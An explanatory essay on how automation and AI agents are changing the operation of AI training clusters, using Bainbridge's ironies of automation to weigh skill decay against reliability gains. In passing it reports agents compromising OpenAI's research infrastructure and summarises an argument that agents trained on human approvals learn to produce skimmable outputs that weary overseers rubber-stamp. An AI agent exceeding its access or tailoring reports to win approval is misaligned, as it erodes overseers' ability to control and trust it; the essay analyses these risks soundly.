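# Ironies of automation in running AI training clusters

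## What cluster operators do and how much is already automated

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, and at that scale something breaks several times a day. Operators are the engineers who keep a training run going through these failures, usually on an on-call rota. Over the past few years software has taken over most of their routine work, and during 2026 AI agents began to take on some of the rest. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that once machines handle the ordinary operation of a plant, people are left with only the rare, hard failures and get less of the practice that would prepare them for those. How well her argument fits a training cluster depends on what operators do and how much of that work is already automated.

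### Why one faulty chip can stop a whole run

A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so engineers split the work over thousands of graphics processing units, or GPUs. Usually, groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model and work through their own share of the training data. After every step, which takes about 20 seconds in the largest runs that Meta has described, the groups exchange gradients, which are the adjustments to the model's parameters that each group has computed from its share. The groups add these up and apply the sum, so they all begin the next step with identical copies. No group can begin that step until the sum is complete, so if one GPU fails, all the others have to wait, and if one slows down, they wait a little at every step. For this reason, operators of a 504-GPU cluster repeatedly withdrew servers that still worked but had become slow, as the infrastructure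 company Lablup recounts in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026).

The run also cannot simply drop the dead chip and carry on, because the software that carries the exchange generally needs a fixed list of members when it starts (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). Every GPU has to go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and reconnect. Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions, more than eight a day, during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

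The usual measure of the damage is the effective training time ratio, which is productive training time divided by total elapsed time. Salpekar and colleagues, who also work at Meta, expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, and a full restart takes up to 10 minutes. If it takes the full 10, only 8 minutes in every 18 are left for training, a ratio of 44%. Their design raises the ratio to 80% by restarting only the copy of the model with the failed GPU while the other copies continue training. One failed chip therefore doesn't have to stop the whole run, though it still does under the standard design, which most large runs use.

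### One failure from alarm to explanation

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a network card that failed in one server while Reflection AI, a company that trains open-weight models, was training its first release. The failure should have produced an error and ended the job. Instead the job hung, because the installed version of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging results between GPUs, had a bug that kept the error from getting through.

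A person or a program first has to notice that something is wrong. In Reflection's case, a watchdog timer eventually killed the stalled job. Such timers are slow. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical wait of 30 or 60 minutes, during which a hung job writes no logs. Before automation, people had to notice problems themselves. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, used to get an alert only once a job had stopped entirely, so a run that had merely slowed down could continue that way for some time.

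The next step is finding the faulty machine, which used to take the most labour. Deng and colleagues describe a case in which one degraded connection inside one server slowed a 128-machine job for 40 minutes. The engineer in charge checked the model settings, how the job split its work, and the software dependencies. The network team checked traffic, packet loss, drivers and routing, and the storage and hardware teams inspected disks, processors and network cards. In seven months of data from 2023, finding the machine by hand took over half an hour on average and sometimes days.

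Software now does much of this by comparing machines. Machines in a training job do nearly the same work, so one whose readings differ from the others' is suspected of being faulty. Minder, a detector Deng and colleagues built on this idea, reacts in 3.6 seconds on average, and about nine in ten of its alarms are correct. Meta's tool finds the GPU that all the others are waiting for. It identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 hangs, but engineers had caused these deliberately in jobs of a few hundred GPUs, and unplanned faults may well be more complicated.

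At Microsoft, replacing a faulty server used to take days. Operators detected the fault and filed a support ticket, then a second team verified the fault by hand and removed the server. *SIGMA* (2025), from the research group that ran this cluster, describes software that now opens the ticket, attaches the evidence and moves the job to healthy servers. Reflection's repair system reboots a suspect server, turns its power off and on, or passes it to the vendor. The server must then pass a stress test of at least two hours before it rejoins the cluster.

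Last, the run restarts from its checkpoint. *OPT* (2022) records that Meta's engineers did this by hand at least 35 times in two months while training OPT-175B, a language model that preceded Llama 3. Each time, they paused the run, ran diagnostic tests, removed the bad servers and resumed from the last checkpoint. Scripts do this today, but restarts are still slow. On Beam, a restart typically lost about an hour, because the cluster needed a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed.

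The work described so far is mitigation, which means getting the run going again. Diagnosis means finding out why it stopped. For the network card, this meant discovering the bug in NCCL, which Reflection's engineers then worked around until the next version fixed it. Teams can mitigate a failure without diagnosing it, and sometimes prefer to. Wan and colleagues make this a design principle at ByteDance. When a quick search fails, their system removes a whole group of suspect machines rather than leaving thousands of GPUs idle while it finds out exactly which one is faulty. This makes economic sense, but it means a run can be healthy again while nobody knows what was wrong with it. Diagnosis can also take much longer than mitigation. Microsoft's cluster lost about 43 minutes of training to one numerical bug that took four days to diagnose.

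How hard a failure is to diagnose depends a good deal on its symptoms. Wan and colleagues call a failure explicit when an error message or exit code points towards its source. For example, when a GPU drops off its server's internal connection, the driver records error code 79. An implicit failure gives no such signal. The job hangs, slows down or produces an invalid loss value (the loss measures the model's error), and the cause could be a chip, a cable or the code. One communication hang at ByteDance took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. Silent data corruption, in which hardware returns wrong results without reporting an error, is the worst kind. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to absurd values. Engineers found the faulty server by tracing those parameters to the machine that held them.

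### Fixed rules and operations agents

Most of the automation so far follows fixed rules, with an engineer deciding in advance which symptom triggers which action. On Lablup's list, for example, error code 79 triggers a server reboot, code 119 a GPU reset and code 31 only a job restart. When a job dies, the software retries it, at a median interval of 11 minutes. Four of the twelve retry sequences ended in a working run, compared with one in eight manual recoveries. But twelve is a small sample, and people may well have been left with the harder cases.

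Such rules now handle much of the recovery from failures. Even for OPT-175B, Meta's engineers estimated that there were more than 70 automatic restarts alongside 35 manual ones. By the Llama 3 run, they reported significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. On Microsoft's cluster, the share of hardware failures that software resolved alone rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July, and the average recovery time fell from 2.5 hours to under 10 minutes. (The Microsoft team also writes that recovery in March relied entirely on people, which seems to conflict with the 43%.) These figures aren't directly comparable, because Meta's engineers leave "significant" undefined and Microsoft's percentage covers only hardware, but together they show that recovery has become more automated.

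The most recent account of what operators still do comes from Reflection. Two people are on call at any time, in 24-hour shifts with a handover meeting between them. They get an alert when a failure has not recovered by itself within an expected period, or when the loss or the gradients jump. They write every failure, restart and fix into a shared logbook, which later shifts can search. During about four weeks of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks, the team recorded 99 failures, and automation resolved 89 of them. Two needed a person after automatic recovery had failed, seven more recovery attempts were interrupted, and it is unclear from the record who fixed the last one. Recovery was easier than in the synchronous runs described above, because most of the chips were generating attempts and could recover locally without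 stopping the training. Still, with only ten other failures in about 28 shifts, the people on call had none to deal with on most days.

An operations agent is an AI model with tools that can read logs, query measurements, form a hypothesis about the cause of a fault, test it and write a fix, without a rule for that particular case. The Microsoft team uses both rules and agents. Rules catch known faults. For an unknown fault, an agent built on a language model compares measurements across servers, proposes a cause and narrows the search until one server stands out. A second agent turns the finding into a new detection rule, checks it against past data and adds it to the list. Experts used to do this work, and it was slow. However, most of the drop in recovery time came in April 2025, the month rule-based recovery began.

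### How far agents have entered the work

The best-known claim comes from OpenAI. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), which announced a new coding model in February, OpenAI wrote that its research team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to "monitor and debug the training run for this release". According to OpenAI, Codex also tracked patterns over the course of training and proposed fixes. The announcement mentions other jobs, such as finding out why a cache performed badly and adding GPUs when user traffic surged, but these belong to serving, which means running a finished model for its users. Serving handles thousands of separate requests, and a fault in one machine need not stop the rest, so success there is only weak evidence of success in a synchronous training run. OpenAI does not report how many failures occurred during the training run, how often diagnoses were wrong, or whether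 Codex could restart or change anything without a person's approval.

Seven months later OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) added some numbers, mostly about researchers and their experiments. Between January and August, researchers' use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs grew notably. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Traffic in a main internal support channel also fell. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. These findings don't isolate the on-call engineers of a flagship run, but they do suggest that fewer questions about broken experiments now reach the people who used to answer them.

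Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which gives figures up to May 2026, describes one incident in more detail. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, the company's model, a short text description and access to the cluster. Claude tried one environment setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, where Anthropic would have expected two to three days of work. It is a real diagnosis of a training failure and the most impressive case among these accounts, but it is a single case that Anthropic chose. A crash that affects tens of thousands of jobs also gives an investigator far more chances to test a hypothesis than one enormous run that has hung once.

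At Meta, an agent runs training experiments for the models that rank advertisements, which are very different from frontier language models. The agent launches jobs, consults a list of common failure patterns when one fails, and adapts within limits that engineers set beforehand (Meta, 2026). Engineers approve the plan and the computing budget, and the agent pauses or halts runs that reach the budget limit. NVIDIA (2026) also reports using agents to run GPU clusters, where engineers often have to search several dashboards to find the cause of a problem.

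Other reports describe AI handling incidents in related work outside training clusters. Meta's investigation agent for recommendation systems has handled more than 1,000 incidents and matched senior on-call engineers about 80% of the time, according to the talk abstract for @Scale's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026). In data infrastructure, an OpenAI agent repaired a failed data export overnight while the engineer on call slept, Laura Entis reports for Every. She also describes a change in engineers' work that is relevant to training clusters, in which an engineer on a neighbouring team who once debugged an incident and moved on may now also write instructions so that Codex can correct similar problems in future. Anthropic uses Claude on incidents in its services. Its reliability engineer Alex Palcuie says in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026) that, in his experience, Claude reads logs superbly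 but still confuses correlation with causation.

Figures are missing for how often an agent misdiagnoses a problem in a training run and how much damage the wrong fix does, which an operator would want to know first. Anthropic's nearest figure is a 76% success rate on open-ended tasks, but it covers coding work in general, and another copy of Claude judges success. There is almost as little information about which actions need human approval. OpenAI states that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, but this leaves open whether an agent may restart a failed job overnight without approval. Such permissions matter. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training.

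Some engineers want to go further and put agents on call as first responders, with a tool for paging a human when they meet something truly new. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses one such proposal and treats it as control-system automation, since operations work consists of actions that keep a system healthy. Bainbridge's analysis would then apply, because machines would handle the ordinary failures and people would remain responsible for the rest. An Anthropic employee describes what that responsibility can feel like on days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

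A remark like that doesn't measure skill, and no published study appears to have tested how well training-cluster engineers diagnose failures before and after automation. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from aviation, medicine and other kinds of software work. There are two questions to answer, and they are easy to confuse. The first is whether engineers lose the ability to diagnose failures, or never gain it, when machines do most of the diagnosing. The second is whether, if so, the lab becomes more fragile, meaning that it should expect to lose more from the incidents its automation cannot resolve.

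## The case that automation weakens the engineers

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In both, a machine runs the process and a person takes over when something abnormal happens. Bainbridge gives several independent reasons why people in that position get worse at taking over, and some of them fit training clusters much better than others.

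### The tasks that designers leave behind

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to get rid of them. The designer can automate only the tasks he knows how to specify, so the operator keeps the rest, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Nobody chose these tasks to suit people's strengths, and designers may have given little thought to helping people do them.

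Clusters fit this description closely. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues found that removing a machine flagged by live checks fixed about 33% of failures. Trying again fixed another 23%, and undoing a recent code change fixed 9%. None of these fixes requires anyone to understand the fault. Choosing a fix is harder when one symptom can have several causes. Among ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, 21 of one month's 26 hangs came from the infrastructure and 5 from the engineers' code. But the code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to. Fixed rules for reading logs are bad at distinguishing such causes.

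The tasks left to people change as engineers find new rules. Researchers at Meta used to exclude bad servers by hand, based on past experience. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes software that took this over. It looks for "lemon nodes", servers that keep causing failures although they pass their health checks, and it found 40 of them with more than 85% accuracy. In the system that *Guard* (2026) describes, an automated procedure examines servers that are partly failing for no visible reason, but when the same server came back three times within a week, a person marked it for replacement without finishing the procedure. That decision looks simple enough to automate too. People keep the work that nobody has yet turned into a rule, and much of it will be novel incidents, meaning failures whose cause matches no earlier case or written procedure.

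### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Bainbridge next considers manual control. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Physical skills, especially the timing and size of each adjustment, deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may control it no better than a beginner when he takes over. The process will also usually need more skill than normal, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

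This step of the argument doesn't apply well to clusters. Nobody steers a training run by hand, and a restart script still works after a year without use. An engineer may have forgotten which options a command takes, but looking them up takes minutes. However, Bainbridge points out that an operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from his own mistake. Cluster engineers have much the same difficulty when they install new code and the run fails after the restart. As Wan and colleagues note, it is then hard to tell whether the new code or the hardware caused the failure.

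Bainbridge's account of knowledge fits much better. An operator in an unusual situation has to come up with a new strategy, which requires knowing how the process behaves. According to Bainbridge, people retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practice mostly doesn't stick. People can therefore lack the skill for two reasons. Those who once had it can lose it through disuse, which is called skill decay, and newcomers may never acquire it because machines do the work that would have taught it.

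Automation can deprive engineers of feedback as well as practice. Wan and colleagues describe a run that hung while it was evaluating the model. Their software removed six machines, brought in spares and resumed training. The team learned that two of the six had defective GPU cores only after several days of stress tests in the background. An engineer who guessed the cause when the run hung would have had to check back days later to find out whether the guess was right. Engineers who search for the fault by hand get feedback, though sometimes misleading, each time they swap out a machine and try again.

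Restarting runs by hand may have taught engineers little beyond how to restart them. Bainbridge herself cites research showing that practice in recognising known faults does not prepare people for unknown ones. If the routine work taught little, engineers lose less to automation than her argument implies. They probably learned more from long searches through settings, drivers and network counters, but software has been taking over a good part of that work too.

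Bainbridge also reports a concern that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. The engineers who restarted OPT-175B by hand are like those former manual operators, and their successors get fewer chances to practise. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an openly released language model, describes how a short test of each GPU before a job made it practical to restart failed jobs automatically, so that fewer interruptions needed a person. A lab could automate in this way for years without noticing any harm, as long as enough engineers with manual experience stayed, so its good record over those years would be weak evidence about what happens once they leave.

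### The current picture of a run

An operator running a plant keeps a picture of its state in his head, which Bainbridge calls working storage. It consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions he has already made and can use later. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who suddenly has to take over from a machine has not had that time, and he can either act on very little information or spend time finding out more. Lacking this picture is called loss of situation awareness, and it can happen to an expert whose skill is intact.

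For a training run, the current picture includes the recent code changes, the machines suspected of faults and the shape of the loss curve, all of which can change quickly. On one 1,000-GPU job, Wan and colleagues counted 28 separate stretches of training in ten days, each beginning with a restart. Their system also holds non-urgent code changes until the next recovery, or for about a day if nothing fails. This avoids an extra restart, but an engineer who sleeps through the recovery may wake up to a run with different code. A jump in the loss is then harder to explain, because it could come from the new code, a change in the training data or a faulty chip.

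Recognizing suspect machines can also depend on following the cluster's work. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. The cluster did not record the speed of each training step, so operators found slow servers only by noticing that some sessions ran more slowly than others. Someone who hadn't been following the sessions could not have made that comparison.

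Still, the comparison with a control room overstates the problem. ByteDance keeps every code change in a database, and Reflection has its shared logbook, so a newcomer to an incident can read much of what has happened. These records omit some things, such as a colleague's unspoken suspicion that a certain server would fail again. But a stopped run, unlike an aircraft in flight, doesn't change while the engineer reads, and Bainbridge makes an exception for processes that are cheap to shut down. She also concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have no time pressure, though thousands of idle GPUs do create financial pressure.

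A second difference is that the people who train models keep changing the run while it is under way, whereas plant operators rarely rebuild a running plant. Of all the incidents ByteDance recorded over three months, 17% were restarts that engineers chose to make, mostly to improve the code or try a new configuration. Engineers who make these changes will stay familiar with much of the system, although in a large lab they may not be the people on call for the hardware.

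### Watching a machine that decides better

Bainbridge argues that watching automation is harder than it may seem. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so they need an alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Cluster teams have largely accepted this limit on attention and rely on automatic alerts. But they still have to notice when the alerts fail, as Reflection found when a bug suppressed the error from its failed network card.

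Her other objection is that nobody can check in real time that each of the machine's decisions is correct, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. People can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them. When a job hangs, for instance, ByteDance's software collects the stack trace of every training process, which shows what each was doing when it stopped, and removes the group of machines whose traces differ from the majority. An engineer could not repeat that comparison across thousands of processes before approving the removal. He can see whether the run starts again, which is a fairly good check on a hang but is no check on silent data corruption, because a run that computes wrong numbers may continue normally.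 In one such case Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of offline stress tests to find the faulty machines.

Automation can also hide a fault while it grows. A controller that keeps correcting for a drift keeps the readings normal until it can't correct any further. J. Paul Reed, who manages incident operations at the financial technology company Chime, gives the example of an autopilot that holds a plane straight against a failing rudder until it reaches its limit and disconnects, and the plane swerves (Reed, in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a conference talk from November 2025). Automatic restarts in a cluster can hide faults in the same way. If a failed job's machines pass all their tests, ByteDance's system treats the failure as temporary and restarts the job. This is often right, but a connection that fails once a week, then every other day and then every few hours will produce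 only successful recoveries for a long time. The software logs each recovery, so the fault stays well hidden only if nobody thought to have another program count the recoveries and raise an alarm, much as Meta's does for lemon nodes.

### An invented incident

This incident is invented, but many of its details resemble ones that cluster teams have reported. A company is training a model on 1,000 servers. For three weeks, software recovers the run from every failure without paging anyone. Six of the failures are hangs. Each time, the software can't narrow the fault to one machine, so it removes a group of suspect servers, brings in spares and resumes from the last checkpoint. The removed servers pass their stress tests and return to the pool. The latest recovery also installs new data-loading code that had been waiting for a restart. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the run hangs again. The software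 goes through the same procedure twice more, but the run hangs within the hour both times, so it pages the engineers on call.

The cause is a worn optical link between two network switches. The link drops data when traffic is heavy, and all the servers that the software removed had been sending data across it. Each removal shifted some of the traffic elsewhere for a few days, so each recovery seemed to work while the link kept getting worse.

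Suppose first that the engineers on call have never restarted a run by hand. They find timeout messages from a dozen servers and remove those servers, but a server that reports a timeout is often waiting for another server, and the run hangs again. Then they undo the new code because it is the most recent change. The run works for 50 minutes, then hangs after everyone has gone back to bed. In the morning they call the network team, and training resumes nine hours after the first page.

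Now suppose the engineers had restarted earlier runs by hand many times. They also slept through the past three weeks, so they know no more about the state of this run than the first team did. But they have learned to distrust the server that reports the timeout, and they find it odd that all the removed servers passed their tests. They list every server removed in the six hangs and look for something the servers have in common, which leads them to the link. They route traffic around it, and training resumes after two hours.

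The seven-hour difference is made up, so it isn't evidence, but the example helps separate the deficits. Both teams lack situation awareness and can regain it from the logs, but only the second team knows which part of the logs to read. The first team never acquired that skill. If the second team had forgotten it after years without handling a broken run, that would be skill decay. Experience could also have misled the second team. If their last three hangs had all come from bad code, they might well have started by undoing the new code, as the beginners did. A program could have listed the removed servers and found the shared link if someone had thought of it in advance. An operations agent might have thought of it that night, in which case neither team's skill would have mattered much.

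### The argument as people make it today

Most of the people who now apply Bainbridge's argument to software engineers work on online services rather than training clusters. Reed worries most about what happens when an engineer is paged. By then the automation has tried several things, so the engineer has to work out both what it did and what was originally wrong. Reed is also uneasy about runbooks, the written procedures for known problems. Companies call in engineers for their expertise and then tell them to follow instructions, an irony that Bainbridge noted in operator training.

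One of Reed's stories is about a team that was moving a service from the programming language Java to Go. During an incident, the team had an AI model translate a piece of the Java code. Hardly anyone on the team knew Go, so they struggled to review the result, and it caused a second incident. Reed guesses that this made the whole affair two to three times longer, though he admits he can't prove it. The story shows what can happen when people can't judge a machine's work, but it isn't evidence that automation made them unable to, because the engineer who knew the service had left.

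Reed also cites a study of nurses who worked with AI predictions. With the most accurate predictions, they did 53% to 67% better than without AI, and with the most misleading ones they did 96% to 120% worse. The study isn't evidence that the nurses' skills had faded, because it looked at how they followed bad advice in the moment. But it suggests why fading skills would be harmful, since someone has to notice when the advice is bad. Reed insists that he is not an "AI hater" and asks which jobs in an incident AI is fit for.

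An essay by Great Circle, an incident-management consultancy, puts more weight on the loss of knowledge. Engineers who deploy, tune and repair a system also learn its weak points and what it looks like when healthy. When AI takes over that work, they stop learning, and after six months their understanding of the system may be six months out of date. The essay argues that this is happening faster than it did in aviation, where automation arrived over decades. That seems plausible for clusters, where software took over much of the recovery work within a few years. However, the six-month example is hypothetical, and the essay offers no measurements. It also states explicitly that it does not oppose automation.

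Hamed Silatani, who runs Uptime Labs, describes the same moment as Reed in an interview with Kalache, *Every pilot is ready for engine failure*. As AI tools fix the trivial incidents, he says, people get only the hard ones, and are told that everything easy has failed and it is now up to them. He adds that a company has to train everyone even if only one incident still needs a person, because it can't know when that incident will come. Uptime Labs sells simulated incidents for training engineers, so it profits if companies believe this. Silatani also points out that very few pilots have ever had an engine fail, yet all of them are ready for it. If that is true, people can learn a skill without practising on real failures, and automation need not weaken anyone whose employer pays for the training.

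InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, a discussion among Uptime Labs, Chime and Rootly, which sells incident-management software, names four connected risks: incidents get harder, skills fade, responders arrive without context, and people stay responsible for decisions they no longer have the expertise to make with confidence. Bainbridge had already described the fourth as a job that is very boring and very responsible, with no chance to acquire the qualities it needs. The participants also suggested that AI may increase the number of incidents, because it lets companies write and change far more software. Reed says AI's main effect on his own work has been more incidents. This is in tension with the worry about lost practice, since more incidents would mean more practice unless automation resolves the extra ones too. Bainbridge noticed that operators who get frequent alarms throughout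 the day also get plenty of experience. Reflection's engineers, by contrast, had nothing to fix on most days of the reinforcement learning run.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the most far-reaching version of this case in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper about AI agents in general. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing down the abilities it requires. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can read them, and it keeps asking for approval until people approve without looking closely. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

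Something similar could happen in a cluster. Suppose an agent proposes a cause for a failure, an engineer approves the fix, and the run restarts. The team might record the diagnosis as correct, although the restart alone may have removed the symptom. Later agents and new engineers could then learn the wrong cause from the logbook. No cluster team appears to have reported such a case.

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. The first reply is reasonable, but much of their evidence concerns people who use AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays or code. That evidence supports the claim that people who hand over a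 task get less practice at it. The stronger claim, that supervision itself causes the harm, needs evidence about people who supervise agents over long periods.

### The objection about human variability

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, apply Bainbridge's idea of an irony to the field that studies people at work. They argue that human factors specialists treat the variability of human performance as a liability and try to remove it through training, procedures, design and automation. In practice, systems work because people vary what they do. One of their examples is a monitor for patients on heart-lung bypass. Before every operation, staff had to relabel its channels and rearrange its display to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so regularly that they called the result the "normal" screen.

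This criticism applies most directly to Bainbridge's first step. Hollnagel and Dekker write that she did not explicitly address the substitution principle, the common assumption that a machine can take over one task and leave everything else unchanged. The assumption fails when tasks affect one another. An engineer who restarts runs by hand may also notice that one server is slower than it was last week and exclude it as a precaution. If software takes over the restarts, engineers may stop noticing slow servers, even though nobody decided that they should. The tasks left to them are then harder than they look on a list, which strengthens Bainbridge's case.

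The criticism also applies to Bainbridge's point about manual control, where she compares operators by how few adjustments they make and how smoothly the output moves. That is a rather machine-like standard, but it matters little here because fine control hardly matters in a cluster. Her points about memory, hidden faults and operators' understanding of the system's current state are unaffected, because people forget what they don't use whether or not their variability is an asset.

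If Hollnagel and Dekker are right, incident records understate what people contribute, because no log contains the failures that an engineer's small adjustments prevented. But they offer no way to count those prevented failures, and human variability also causes failures, which the logs do record. In ByteDance's sample, for example, engineers' code caused two thirds of the illegal memory accesses.

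### From weaker engineers to larger losses

Suppose that Bainbridge is right and engineers do get worse at diagnosis. It doesn't follow that the lab is worse off, because automation also prevents losses. Let *a* be the share of failures that automation resolves and *s* the hours of training it saves on each of them. Let *d* be the extra hours that each remaining failure costs because the engineers are less skilled. Automation then does more harm than good only if

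(1 − *a*) × *d* > *a* × *s*.

*From Detection to Recovery* reports a median downtime of 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery, a saving of 1.4 hours. If automation resolves nine failures in ten, about the share on Reflection's reinforcement learning run, lost skill would cancel that saving only if it made each remaining failure last 12.6 hours longer. At 98%, the share of hardware failures that Microsoft reported, each would have to last almost 69 hours longer. These figures come from different clusters, and people may have handled the harder cases in the first one, which would exaggerate the saving. Even so, lost skill has to add many hours to each remaining failure before it outweighs ordinary reliability gains. Slow diagnosis alone won't add that much downtime, because a run can continue while people look for the cause. Microsoft spent four days searching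 for a numerical bug but lost only about 43 minutes of training.

Averages can mislead, though, if a few failures cause most of the damage. If silent data corruption spoiled two weeks of training because nobody on the team recognised an odd loss curve, the team would lose 336 hours. Automation would save that much on 240 ordinary failures, or roughly four weeks of such failures at the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3. The two sides of the inequality are also connected. As *a* rises, engineers get less practice, so *d* may rise too. Bainbridge gives a reason to expect this, but she does not estimate how large *d* becomes or how often the very damaging failures occur. She concludes only that automating a process does not necessarily remove its difficulties.

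Some engineers accept that manual skills will fade and see no reason to prevent it. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google is handing the operation of its services to AI agents, and call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills artificially. They want engineers to set the limits within which agents act and to prepare the data for evaluating them. But people still handle novel situations at every level of autonomy in their scheme except the highest. The evaluation data also depends on engineers confirming or correcting the software's account of how they ended each incident. While the scheme works this way, someone at Google will need to be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, even if most of the engineers no longer can.

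## The case that automation leaves labs sturdier

People who expect automation to make labs sturdier mostly argue that even if engineers get worse at diagnosis, this would do a lab little harm.

### A training run can stop

Taking over from a machine is hardest when there is little time to respond, and Bainbridge recommends different approaches depending on how much time there is. She writes that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to do it automatically. A pilot can't shut down an aircraft in the air, and has to keep it flying while working out what is wrong. Some plants can keep running for several minutes, which gives an operator time to think before shutting them down by hand. In a pressurised water reactor, a failure can develop within seconds, so only an automatic response is fast enough. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences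 of failure are unacceptable, she advises against building the plant.

A training run is close to the low end of this range, because when it stops, the lab loses only the work done since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. ByteDance's engineers have made both small. The system that Wan and colleagues describe can save a checkpoint after every step, with copies on other machines, while slowing training by less than 1%. It also keeps spare machines that have already passed their checks so that they can join quickly, with four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs reached an effective training time ratio of up to 97%.

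Once a run can stop with little loss, engineers can isolate a fault first and diagnose it later. ByteDance's software, for example, removes a whole group of suspect machines. In a 9,600-GPU job the group might have eight machines, of which only one or two are usually faulty, so the software also removes six or seven healthy ones. Wan and colleagues accept this because the run recovers much sooner. Nobody is waiting for the removed machines, so engineers can look for the cause without time pressure, which is when Bainbridge thinks people solve problems well.

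The method can even deal with silent data corruption. If the tests find nothing, a retry fails and undoing recent code changes doesn't help, the software replays a smaller version of the job on separate groups of machines. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The software first tests them in six groups of four neighbours, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups them by taking every sixth machine, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 was in both failing groups, so the software removes it, and training can resume before anyone knows what is wrong with it. This assumes that only one machine is faulty, which is usually the case at ByteDance.

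OpenAI also isolates network faults before diagnosing them. Its *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes MRC, a network protocol that spreads each transfer between GPUs over hundreds of paths. If a packet goes missing, MRC immediately stops using the path it took and resends the data by another. It then sends test packets to find out whether the first path had really failed. Switching paths takes microseconds, whereas a conventional network could need seconds or tens of seconds to settle.

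But stopping a job only helps with faults that a person or program has noticed. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4,096-GPU job at the Chinese technology company Tencent in which many steps took more than twice as long as they should have. The job never stopped and no error appeared, but the slowdowns wasted about 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of the job's computing time. That is nearly six hours of the whole job, which by these figures lasted about three and a half days. A ten-minute restart of a 10,000-GPU job wastes about 1,700 GPU-hours, so the slowdowns wasted about as much as 14 such restarts.

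Silent data corruption can be worse, because a wrong number from one GPU spreads through the shared gradients to every copy of the model. Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults. If the corruption began a week before anyone noticed, every checkpoint from that week may contain it, and someone has to judge how far back to go. Replaying the job can find the bad machine, but only after a person suspects a fault or a program flags a possible one.

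Shutting down a run with little loss is therefore a good way to handle crashes and most hangs. Bainbridge's problem then applies only to faults that let the run continue, which may be the ones where diagnostic skill matters most.

### Time for prevention

Palcuie, the Anthropic reliability engineer, calls being on call "a tax we levy on humans" because systems still need people to look after them. An engineer might get paged at 3 a.m. and again at 4:30, then have to be presentable for a meeting at nine. Early in his career, a senior colleague told him that nobody gets promoted for fixing incidents. Companies expect any senior engineer to be able to fix them, and they reward building something that prevents a whole class of incidents. Palcuie hopes that AI models will take over the obvious rollbacks and other standard fixes so that engineers can spend their time on prevention.

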